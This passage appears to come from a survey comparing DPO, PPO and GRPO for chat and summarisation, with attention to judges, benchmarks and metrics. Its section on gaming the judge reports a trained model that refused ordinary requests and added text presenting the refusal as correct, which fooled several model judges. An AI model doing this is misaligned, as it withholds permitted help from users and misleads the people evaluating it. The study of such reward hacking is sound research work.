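Later studies have validated judges on more data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO with Llama 3.1 70B as judge, and checked the judge on 1,920 answers that experts had marked as better than, worse than or equal to a reference answer. Overall agreement with the experts was 81%, but it ranged from 98% on safety to 63% on conciseness, so the overall figure would be a poor guide to whether the judge can detect padding. All the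 tested models came from LLaMA-7B, an older model in the judge's own family. The shared family probably matters little for the ranking, since every method started from the same base, and Janiak and colleagues also checked their results with two GPT-4o models.

### Answers that game the judge

Agreement on ordinary answers does not guarantee that a judge will stay reliable when a model is trained to maximise its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human preferences. They trained smaller judges on its scores, trained chat models with GRPO to maximise the smaller judges' scores, and evaluated the results with gpt-oss-120b.

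Some of the small judges gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. On ordinary answers, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters and a reasoning judge with 8 billion agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well (87.8 and 89.3 out of 100). But models trained with direct judges earned nearly perfect scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with reasoning judges kept improving their scores from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b.

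In the second result, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to score well by refusing ordinary requests and then adding text that presented the refusal as correct. The researchers found this pattern throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected. Rewriting the instructions for the judge, gpt-oss-120b, to warn against it did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, with which the model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

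Using different judges for training and final evaluation would have exposed the models trained with direct judges, but it did not expose this model. In a comparison of methods, such tricks are more likely to help the side that trains on fresh samples against a reward model or judge, because training reinforces whichever sampled answers score well. Offline DPO has no such loop, although it can learn a trick already in its data. If PPO or GRPO wins under a model judge, people should read a random sample of at least 100 answers from each side, including some where the judge was most confident, before anyone accepts the result.

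## Dialogue: benchmarks, metrics and results

The choice of chat benchmark can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.1 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Arena-Hard v2, the same model scored 22.9 and Claude 39.3. With only the AlpacaEval 2 result, the small open model would have appeared to match a much stronger one.

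### What each test measures

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF test set | One reply to a request for help or a harmful request | Later turns, hard problems, needless refusals |
| SafeRLHF | Helpfulness and share of safe answers, from two learned scorers | Needless refusals, the scorers' own errors |
| MT-Bench | Answers to 80 two-turn questions, marked out of 10 by a model judge | Differences between good models |
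| AlpacaEval 2 | Answers to 805 everyday requests, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's | Safety, exact instructions, several turns |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Answers to hard requests and creative writing tasks, compared with a baseline's | Safety, several turns |
| Live human voting | Which of two anonymous answers a visitor prefers | Safety, errors that visitors can't spot |
| MultiChallenge | Whether a model keeps track of instructions and facts over a conversation | Tone and general appeal |

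HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 conversations, each ending in two replies and a human choice between them. It has no official metric. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare new replies with the ones people preferred, while Xu and colleagues also scored replies with a reward model they had not used in training. Results on HH-RLHF are comparable only if they used the same judge and baseline.

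The helpful and harmless halves need separate scores. In He and colleagues' harmlessness test, PPO's replies averaged 29 characters, about the length of "I can't help you with that", and won 82% of comparisons. Offline DPO's replies averaged 115 characters and won 78%. A model can evidently do well on harmful requests by refusing in a few words, and the score doesn't measure whether it also refuses harmless ones. SafeRLHF's safety score has the same gap, although its separate helpfulness score should be low for a model that refuses everything.

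Most of these tests also measure little of a model's ability to hold a conversation. Some HH prompts include earlier turns, but another model wrote the assistant's side of them, so the tested model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Using a simulated user avoids this problem: a second language model plays the customer and responds to whatever the tested model writes. Because the simulated user affects the results, both methods have to be tested with the same one.

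### Which tests still separate models

MT-Bench no longer separates good chat models from one another. He et al. started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored 8.40 out of 10, and trained it against a strong reward model. RLOO raised the score to 8.50, and their own method, DAR, raised it to 8.53. Scores varied by about 0.07 between seeds, more than the 0.03 gap between the two methods.

AlpacaEval 2 scores still respond to training, but a higher score doesn't reliably mean a better model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that further training against a reward model kept raising AlpacaEval scores while scores fell on grade-school maths and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on more data raised PPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.1% to 31.6%, but the average over all 11 benchmarks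 fell from 62.2 to 61.8.

A small human study gives another reason for caution. An 8-billion-parameter model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained with GRPO beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by 46.7 to 42.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and by 33.2 to 16.3 on WildBench, which scores answers to real user requests against a checklist on a scale from −100 to 100. In a blind ranking of answers to 50 WildBench prompts, however, people preferred the Llama model 60% of the time. With so few prompts the standard error is about 7 points, so people may have no preference, but the ranking does not support the smaller model's large lead on WildBench.

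*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the harder tests. It describes how a team at Amazon trained an open chat model, and compares that model with nine other open models of similar size (100 to 122 billion parameters). IFBench, in the last row, is a newer version of IFEval with 58 unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

| | Models with a score | Lowest | Highest |
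|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 6 | 54.6 | 90.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 4 | 45.4 | 61.5 |
| MultiChallenge | 7 | 36.0 | 65.8 |
| IFEval | 9 | 79.5 | 95.4 |
| IFBench | 8 | 29.3 | 76.9 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in set-up, because six of the models' scores came from other public sources. It is still wide enough to show that Arena-Hard v2, MultiChallenge and IFBench can distinguish models of this size. Scores on IFEval are close to the maximum, as are the best models' scores on the hard-prompt half of Arena-Hard v2. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023, as the Arena-Hard baseline, and beating it 90% of the time leaves little room for improvement. Comparing DPO's answers directly with PPO's solves that problem because it doesn't rely on an old baseline.

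Arena-Hard isn't safe from gaming either, as Liu and colleagues' request-refusing model showed with its high score on the creative writing part.

On live voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own requests and vote between two anonymous answers, so the results don't depend on a fixed set of prompts or a single model judge. These votes have their own biases, however, which show up in models trained on them. When *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained a model with DPO on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.8, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. With votes from 2024, the safety score was lower still, at 58.1. Voters also tend to choose long answers. In the Arena votes that Chang and colleagues examined, the chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624. Some of the extra length was probably useful, but a method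 is likely to gain votes simply by producing longer answers.

A research team usually can't get thousands of public votes for an experimental checkpoint. A private blind vote on a few hundred prompts is more practical, and the team can choose raters who know the subject.

### A set of tests for a new comparison

No single test covers helpfulness, harmlessness and several turns. A reasonable set for late 2026 would be:

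- Arena-Hard v2 for helpfulness, with each method's answers judged against the other's, separate results for hard prompts and creative writing, and average answer lengths.
- SafeRLHF prompts for harmlessness, together with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous ("How do I kill a Python process?" is the type). A model that refuses everything would get full marks for safety on the first and fail the harmless half of the second.
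- MultiChallenge for conversations of several turns, plus perhaps 100 conversations with a simulated user if the product depends on long exchanges.
- IFBench as a check on the judge. A program decides whether an answer has the required number of words or avoids a forbidden one, so a persuasive style can't raise the score.

The HH-RLHF test set is worth adding only for comparison with older papers. On its helpful half, online DPO won 90% of He and colleagues' comparisons, which leaves little room to show that another method is better. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 can be left out, or reported for the same reason.

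Small models may score close together at the low end of harder benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues' models scored between 5 and 11 on Arena-Hard v2 after SFT, so comparing methods head-to-head is more useful than scoring each one against a strong baseline.

### The missing PPO model in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested dialogue on the single-turn HH prompts. No standard SFT model existed for the task, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies and then applied DPO. For PPO, they used a public 6-billion-parameter model that someone else had trained on the HH data. They tried several prompts and sampling temperatures but could not get it to beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. The most likely explanation is that the PPO model was badly trained, since it failed to beat an untuned model less than half its size.

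They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO, citing their summarisation results and the fact that both methods optimise for high reward. DPO did as well as this proxy or better, and was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the human-preferred ones according to GPT-4.

The proxy has a limitation that PPO does not share. Selecting the best of $N$ samples can move the output distribution only a limited distance from the starting model:

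$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad N = 128 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{KL} \le 3.86$$

PPO can move much further from the reference model than best-of-128 can. In the same paper's experiment on film reviews, the target KL for PPO ranged from 3 to 12. Greater drift may produce better replies or merely exploit the reward model, and we can't tell from best-of-128 which would have happened here. The human check of GPT-4's judgements also covered only summaries. The dialogue result is decent evidence that DPO improves on SFT, but little evidence about whether DPO matches PPO.

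### Xu and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison with a tuned PPO model that the DPO paper lacked, using Llama-2-7B as the base for every method. The first column below gives the score from a reward model that none of the methods used in training. The other columns give GPT-4's verdicts, counting a tie as half a win.

| | Held-out reward | Win rate against human-preferred replies | Win rate against SFT | PPO's win rate against it |
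|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.611 | 65.5% | 68.5% | 56% |
| DPO in rounds | 0.678 | 64.0% | 70.5% | 54% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 67.5% | 72.5% | |

PPO leads in every column, though its leads in GPT-4's verdicts are small. In the direct comparison with offline DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO 42% of the time and DPO 30%, with 28% ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives PPO a score of 56%. If GPT-4 judged 100 prompts, the standard error on that score would be about 4 points, and the result would be compatible with no difference between the methods. With 1,000 prompts, the error would be 1.3 points and the lead would be clear.

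DPO in rounds trains on replies from the model itself, with labels from a reward model, so it offers a way to divide PPO's lead in held-out reward:

$$0.718 - 0.611 = \underbrace{(0.678 - 0.611)}_{0.067,\ \text{fresh labelled replies}} + \underbrace{(0.718 - 0.678)}_{0.040,\ \text{everything else}}$$

By this calculation, fresh data accounts for 63% of the lead. This assumes that fresh data would help PPO exactly as much as it helps DPO, and that sampling in rounds helps as much as sampling continuously. If continuous sampling is better, some of the remaining 0.040 is also due to fresh data. The 0.067 combines the effects of new replies and new labels, which these runs can't separate.

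The remaining 0.040 also includes effects other than reinforcement learning. PPO without the three improvements described earlier scored 0.706, which reduces the remainder to 0.028. The checkpoint selection discussed above may also have helped PPO.

PPO's lead over offline DPO breaks down differently when GPT-4 is the judge. Against the human-preferred replies, switching from offline DPO to DPO in rounds lowered the win rate by 1.5 points, and switching from that to PPO raised it by 3.5. Against SFT, each step added 2 points. In the direct comparisons, PPO scored 6 points above even against offline DPO and 4 points above even against DPO in rounds. Most of the benefit of fresh data therefore appears only in the reward model's scores. Perhaps there were too few prompts for GPT-4's verdicts to show a real improvement, or perhaps the reward model that labelled the replies and the one that scored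 them share some biases that GPT-4 doesn't have. The 63% figure shouldn't be quoted without naming the reward model as its source.

### SafeRLHF and the starting model

Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap on SafeRLHF. They trained their first SFT model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers whose style differs from SafeRLHF's. They then continued SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers and ran both methods again. The helpfulness score is relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset, and higher is better.

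| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | None | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| SFT on Alpaca | DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| SFT on Alpaca | PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Extra SFT on safe answers | DPO | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Extra SFT on safe answers | PPO | 4.47 | 99.6% |

With the second starting model, DPO's share of safe answers rose from 55.4% to 71.8% and its helpfulness improved by 2.57. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a better match between the starting model and the preference data. That is plausible, but the extra training also taught the model directly how to write safe answers, which would raise the safety score even if the match made no difference. Extra SFT on a mixture of safe and unsafe SafeRLHF answers would have been a better test of their explanation.

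Between the first starting model and the second, PPO's lead in safety shrank from 44 points to 28, partly because PPO was already near 100% and had little room to improve. Its lead in helpfulness rose slightly, from 5.88 to 6.09.

Iterative DPO closed the safety gap with PPO. After one round of training on its own answers, 86.7% of its answers were safe, and after two rounds 99.7% were. Its helpfulness score stayed around −3 through all four rounds, more than 7 points below PPO from the same starting model. Earlier tests with Llama 1 showed the same pattern. Iterative DPO gave 100% safe answers against PPO's 98.6%, but scored −2.79 on helpfulness against PPO's 0.66. On this dataset, fresh samples were enough for DPO to match PPO on safety, but PPO remained far better at combining safety with helpfulness.

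Both scores come from learned models that the dataset's creators released. Xu and colleagues did not use these models in training, but the models were probably trained on the same kind of labels as the policies. Having people check a few hundred answers would show whether PPO's safe answers are as helpful as their scores suggest.

### Five datasets and eleven benchmarks

Xu and colleagues used narrow datasets and a separate test for each. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* instead trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model built on Llama 2, on five preference datasets and tested every resulting model on the same 11 benchmarks. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's.

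| Preference data | All benchmarks | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | +0.6 | +0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | +1.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | +0.1 | +0.4 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | +0.3 | −1.0 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | **+0.7** | **+0.1** | **−2.5** | **+2.3** |

PPO scores higher than DPO overall on all five datasets, with a statistically significant average lead of 0.7 points (p < 0.05). Much of this small lead comes from reasoning and coding, where PPO gained 1.3 and 2.9 points on average. PPO models were more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain part of the reasoning gain. PPO's apparent safety advantage comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO lost more of the starting model's safety than PPO did.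 Without that dataset, PPO averages 0.2 points below DPO on safety.

Whether PPO or DPO does better on chat depends on the test. They are nearly level on instruction following, which combines two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, PPO leads by an average of 3.4 points. DPO scores higher on truthfulness for four of the five datasets.

The preference dataset affected scores more than whether the model was trained with DPO or PPO. Moving from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised DPO's overall score by 3.2 points and PPO's by 4.3. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model that rates each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A team with a weak dataset would probably gain more by replacing it than by switching from DPO to PPO.

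The same researchers repeated the comparison on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter one 65.8. One sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better method here, but the results table has PPO ahead. PPO led by 56.0 to 50.4 on instruction following, a much larger gap than on Llama 2. Adding unlabelled maths and coding prompts to the PPO run with the larger reward model cut its average to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3, so using extra prompts can also do harm.

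### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons with a real RLHF arm have mostly moved from offline DPO to DPO on the model's own answers. Bhaskar and colleagues trained four starting models with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same 8-billion-parameter reward model and about 7,500 prompts from real users. They trained one version of each model to write out its reasoning before answering and another to answer directly. The table covers the direct versions, which are closest to ordinary RLHF. Each cell gives the average score on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, followed by the IFEval score.

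| Starting model | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 50.5 | 19.3 / 51.4 | 25.2 / 42.0 | 32.1 / 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 / 46.6 | 19.0 / 44.7 | 26.5 / 46.0 | 31.0 / 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 / 70.8 | 26.1 / 71.2 | 37.4 / 62.5 | 35.8 / 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 / 61.6 | 21.3 / 62.1 | 28.6 / 63.8 | 31.8 / 63.0 |

On chat quality, PPO beats DPO by 6 to 11 points, and GRPO beats DPO by 10 to 13. The ranking is the same when the models reason before answering, with GRPO 9 to 14 points ahead of DPO.

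These gaps are hard to reconcile with Lanchantin and colleagues' results, in which online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. Both groups used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The difference may lie in how often DPO received new answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, DPO did much worse than GRPO only when all its answers came from the starting model. Bhaskar and colleagues call their method on-policy DPO because the policy model wrote the pairs, yet their summary of the algorithm describes DPO as offline. If they sampled the pairs only once, the two studies agree. Otherwise, tuning is the most obvious possible explanation, and the loss may matter more than Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest.

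The IFEval scores qualify PPO and GRPO's win. On the two Llama models, both methods' scores fell 8 to 14 points after SFT, while DPO's did not fall. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which cannot reliably detect whether an answer follows an instruction such as "do not use commas". If so, methods that optimise that reward harder would gain more on chat and lose more on exact instructions, and DPO may have avoided the drop only because it optimised less. A fair test would compare the methods after an equal amount of drift from the SFT model.

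The result can also depend on which reinforcement learning algorithm is used for RLHF. Bhaskar and colleagues trained base models directly, without SFT. On Qwen2.5-7B, the chat average was 0.9 for DPO, −22.0 for PPO and 23.5 for GRPO. A paper that used only PPO for RLHF would have reported a large win for DPO, even though GRPO scored far higher than DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, PPO and GRPO both beat DPO by more than 30 points.

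GRPO can do worse than PPO when rewards are unreliable. *DVPO* (2025) tested reinforcement learning methods under deliberately unreliable rewards on dialogue tasks from areas such as travel and healthcare. PPO averaged 85.2%, while GRPO fell to between 30% and 50% in the harder areas. The study did not test DPO. A likely cause of GRPO's drop is that it divides by the spread of scores in a group. Chang and colleagues work through an example with 16 answers, one of which scores higher than the rest. That answer gets an advantage of 3.75 whether its lead is 1.0 or 0.1, so a small grading error can carry as much weight as a real success. In one of their runs, on web search, leaving out the division raised the held-out score by about 6 points. With a noisy reward model, it is safer to include PPO as well as GRPO, or to run GRPO without the division.

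The HH results from He and colleagues, reported earlier, also depend on the algorithm. PPO did worse than offline DPO on helpfulness, but RLOO did better. Spangher and colleagues' study of 17 algorithms also includes HH data, but it is more informative about summarisation.

Much of the literature on chat, including Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper and Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, has no RLHF arm. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, generalised the DPO loss and reported a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, which they described as the best for any model built on Llama 3 8B. They mainly compared their method with DPO and two other families of preference losses.

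Such papers can help a team choose an offline loss, but they can't show that the loss performs as well as RLHF, even when its AlpacaEval score is close to one from an RLHF paper. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues' best model scored 58.7 on the same benchmark, but it started from Llama 3.1, learned to reason before answering and trained on different prompts. Any of these differences could explain the 2.8-point gap between its score and Kim and colleagues' result.

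### How open models train for chat

Several well-known open chat models of 2023 and 2024, including Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct, used DPO. Chang and colleagues' Rufus-Air is an example of a newer approach. It starts from the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air-Base and goes through SFT, then seven more stages: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF.

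The team put RLHF last to limit how long the model trains against a learned reward, which is easier to exploit than a maths answer or a program's test results. They chose GRPO over DPO so that the model would learn from its own answers, but they did not test DPO. Using DPO for the last stage also saves less when a team has already built the systems for several stages of reinforcement learning.

The human preferences enter only indirectly. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the answers, and the HH-RLHF dataset supplied 75,815 prompts but none of its labels. Finding suitable prompts took some trial and error:

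- Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made coding and instruction following worse, so the team removed examples with empty or broken replies.
- HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, had prompts that the reward model struggled to score. The reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following declined.
- Prompts with complicated instructions or tool use did not work either, because the reward model could not tell whether an answer met all the conditions.

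The final run, which included a penalty on long answers, raised the Arena-Hard v2 score from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. Scores for instruction following and competition maths changed by at most 1.3 points. Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama models lost far more on exact instructions, so RLHF does not inevitably cause that loss.

The Arena-Hard gains may be slightly overstated. During training, the team tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard v2 prompts every five steps, and they released the checkpoint from step 29. If those scores influenced the choice of checkpoint, the benchmark was no longer an independent test. Harmlessness was one of the final stage's stated aims, but the results include no safety benchmark to measure the stage's effect on it.

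## Summarisation: benchmarks, metrics and results

Summaries are easier to judge than chat replies because they are short and a rater can check them against the source. Partly for that reason, a collection of Reddit posts has become one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF. In published comparisons on this benchmark, DPO sometimes beats PPO and sometimes loses badly, and PPO often does worse than simpler reinforcement learning algorithms.

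### Reddit TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a summary of a sentence or two. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI turned a filtered set of these posts into a benchmark and asked people to compare pairs of summaries of the same post. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's work and describe the two parts of the data:

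- The SFT data has 116,722 training posts, each with a human-written reference summary of at most 48 tokens.
- The preference data has 92,858 training pairs, each with a person's choice between the two summaries. These summaries can be as long as 169 tokens, although the median is 32 for the chosen ones and 30 for the rejected ones.

The difference in length limits can affect a comparison of DPO and PPO. Offline DPO trains on the preference pairs, including the long ones. PPO trains on its own summaries, which Huang and colleagues stopped at 53 tokens (the same limit, counted with their model's tokeniser). A summary that had not ended by then got a fixed score of −1, which gave PPO training an incentive for finishing early that DPO training lacked. Both models need the same token limit in testing, and the results should include the share of summaries that reach it.

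A small coding mistake can also make summaries too long. Many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space in a batch. Training ignores that token because it is used as filler, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoid this with a separate filler token.

Some of the preference pairs make DPO worse. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained DPO on all the pairs and used its implicit reward to find the pair for each post whose two summaries scored closest. Retraining without those pairs, about 14,000 or 15% of the data, produced better summaries at nearly every level of drift from the reference model. The experiment had no reinforcement learning arm, so it doesn't show whether a reward model would also benefit. A fair comparison on data filtered this way would train both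 DPO and the reward model on the filtered pairs.

CNN/DailyMail is a collection of news articles whose reference summaries are usually several sentences long. In these comparisons it serves as a transfer test, in which a model trained only on Reddit posts summarises news. The TL;DR preference data includes a small validation set of human choices between news summaries, which Huang and colleagues used to test their reward models. The largest model matched human choices on 68.9% of Reddit pairs and 68.6% of news pairs, so what it learned from Reddit transferred almost fully to news.

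### Why ROUGE tracks preference poorly

ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the reference has $m$ words and the summary has $n$, the score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{L}{n}$$

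Suppose the reference is "My boss refused to pay me for overtime".

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My boss agreed to pay me for overtime" | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| "I worked extra hours and got no money for it" | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The first summary is false but keeps seven of the reference's eight words in order, while the second is accurate but shares only the word "for" with the reference.

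ROUGE can also be misleading when the references are weak. Huang and colleagues' best PPO model beat the TL;DR references in nearly 80% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. Once a model writes better summaries than the references, making its summaries more similar to them can raise ROUGE but lower quality.

ROUGE can also disagree with other automatic metrics. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 5,000 news articles from the XSum dataset. They scored the results with ROUGE-L and with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a text with a reference. They also used BLEURT in training, to choose the best and worst of the model's own samples as the preference pair for DPO and to calculate the reward for GRPO.

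| | Llama, BLEURT | Llama, ROUGE-L | Mistral, BLEURT | Mistral, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.626 | 0.361 | 0.641 | 0.230 |
| SFT | 0.685 | 0.487 | 0.641 | 0.258 |
| DPO | 0.665 | 0.435 | 0.655 | 0.193 |
| GRPO | 0.687 | 0.478 | 0.726 | 0.167 |

With Llama, GRPO beats DPO on both BLEURT and ROUGE-L. SFT does about as well as GRPO there, as expected, since it trains the model to imitate the references and both metrics measure closeness to a reference. With Mistral, GRPO has by far the best BLEURT score but the worst ROUGE-L score. The BLEURT lead may come from training on BLEURT, and the low ROUGE-L score may only mean that the model rewords more. Only human raters or an independent judge could show whether the Mistral summaries improved.

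ROUGE is still useful as a cheap alarm. A sudden fall during training often means that a model has stopped writing proper summaries.

### Checking for unsupported claims

A fluent summary can contain claims that the source does not support. Faithfulness checkers look for them, usually in three steps:

1. Split the summary into short claims.
2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
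3. Decide whether those passages support it.

The score is the share of claims that the source supports. AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models built for the last step, and a general language model can do all three steps if prompted suitably. Some other checkers write questions based on the summary, answer them from the source and see whether the answers match.

One of the test posts that Huang and colleagues published shows why a reward model cannot replace such a check. In the post, a mother wakes the writer with a loud television and refuses to turn it down. The writer responds by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat, loudly enough to shake the walls, and the mother shuts off the internet. The table compares summaries from 1-billion-parameter models with the human reference, each split by hand into four claims. A 6.9-billion-parameter model assigned the rewards.

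| Summary | Reward | Supported claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1.34 | 4 of 4 | None |
| PPO | 1.33 | 3 of 4 | The mother's noise shakes the walls |
| DPO | −0.68 | 2 of 4 | The song is on television; the mother turns off the song |

The reward model scores PPO's summary as highly as the reference, although the summary names the wrong person as the source of the noise. Running a checker over a few hundred posts, rather than examining one, could show how often this happens.

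Length affects faithfulness scores too. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, 19% of summaries with four claims contain an error, compared with 34% of summaries with eight. A method that produces longer summaries will have more faulty ones even if its claims are just as reliable. Reporting both the error rate per claim and the share of summaries with an error shows when length is the cause.

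A model can get a perfect faithfulness score by copying one sentence from the source. Evaluations therefore also need to measure coverage, the share of the source's key points that appear in the summary. Annotators can list the key points for each test document once and reuse the list for every method.

Checkers also make mistakes, and they may make more of them on one method's summaries. A checker that often misses support when the wording differs will penalise the model that paraphrases more. Hand-labelling 100 to 200 claims from each method would reveal this bias. As with judges, the checker should not be a model that supplied rewards or labels in training.

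None of the comparisons below uses documents longer than a news article. TL;DR cuts posts at 512 tokens, and the news articles in its preference data fit within about 2,000. In a long report, the evidence for one claim may be spread across distant passages, and a checker that reads one passage at a time can wrongly reject the claim. Datasets such as GovReport (US government reports) and QMSum (meeting transcripts) have long documents, but current models may have seen them in training. A team that needs summaries of long documents would do better to collect a few hundred recent ones and take key points from the beginning, middle and end of each.

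### Win rates at equal length

The regression used by AlpacaEval can correct for a judge's preference for longer answers, but for summaries there is a simpler approach. Sort each method's summaries into groups by their length relative to the reference, calculate the win rate $W_b$ in each group $b$, and average the groups with the same weights $w_b$ for both methods:

$$W = \sum_b w_b W_b$$

In this invented example, DPO and PPO each compete against human references.

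| Length relative to the reference | DPO: share of summaries | DPO: win rate | PPO: share of summaries | PPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.8 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 38% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 40% | 55% | 40% | 54% |
| Over 1.2 | 10% | 70% | 50% | 69% |
| **All summaries** | | **49%** | | **60%** |
| **Same weights (30%, 40%, 30%)** | | **55%** | | **54%** |

PPO leads by 11 points overall, yet DPO is slightly ahead in every group. The whole lead comes from PPO writing longer summaries.

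Huang and colleagues found a difference in win rate that was largely due to summary length. A version of PPO that divides the rewards in each batch by their spread produced shorter summaries and won less often than PPO without this step, but at equal length the two did about equally well. Length did not fully explain PPO's advantage over SFT. PPO wrote longer summaries than SFT, but it also won more often at every length.

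Like the AlpacaEval correction, equal-length comparisons can remove a real improvement, such as when longer summaries win because they cover more of the post. A coverage score can help distinguish this from a judge's preference for length. The groups may also contain different posts, for instance if one model writes long summaries only for complicated stories. Comparing DPO and PPO directly on posts where their summaries differ in length by less than 10% solves this but leaves fewer posts to compare.

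### The DPO paper's results

Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO and PPO to the same SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They used GPT-4 to compare the two resulting models' summaries with the human references, first on TL;DR and then, without further training, on CNN/DailyMail.

| Win rate against references | TL;DR, temperature 0 | CNN/DailyMail, temperature 0 | CNN/DailyMail, temperature 0.25 |
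|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

PPO's win rate on TL;DR was highest at temperature 0. At high temperatures it could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling. More SFT on the preferred summaries barely improved the model, which suggests that DPO learned something from the rejected ones.

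DPO achieved its 4-point lead over PPO even though Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned its $\beta$ and PPO also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO did not use. But the lead is small, and in the human validation study described earlier, changing GPT-4's prompt was enough to reverse the order of the two methods.

DPO's lead over PPO is larger on CNN/DailyMail, at 8 to 10 points. Both methods lose to the reference summaries most of the time, but those losses don't measure how poorly they summarise news. The references changed along with the articles, and models trained on short Reddit summaries may write too little to compete with references several sentences long. The gap between DPO and PPO is more informative because both were compared with the same references. Comparing the lengths of their summaries would show whether DPO won partly by writing more.

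### PPO with four seeds and three model sizes

Huang and colleagues show more clearly how well PPO can perform on TL;DR and how unreliable it can be. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each, using the same learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, for every stage. PPO's win rate against the references rose with model size, reaching the nearly 80% mentioned above.

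Two of the PPO runs at 1 billion parameters, the smallest size, were over-optimised. They achieved higher rewards and drifted far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One of these models ran whole sentences together without spaces. The reward models help to explain why over-optimisation happened at this size.

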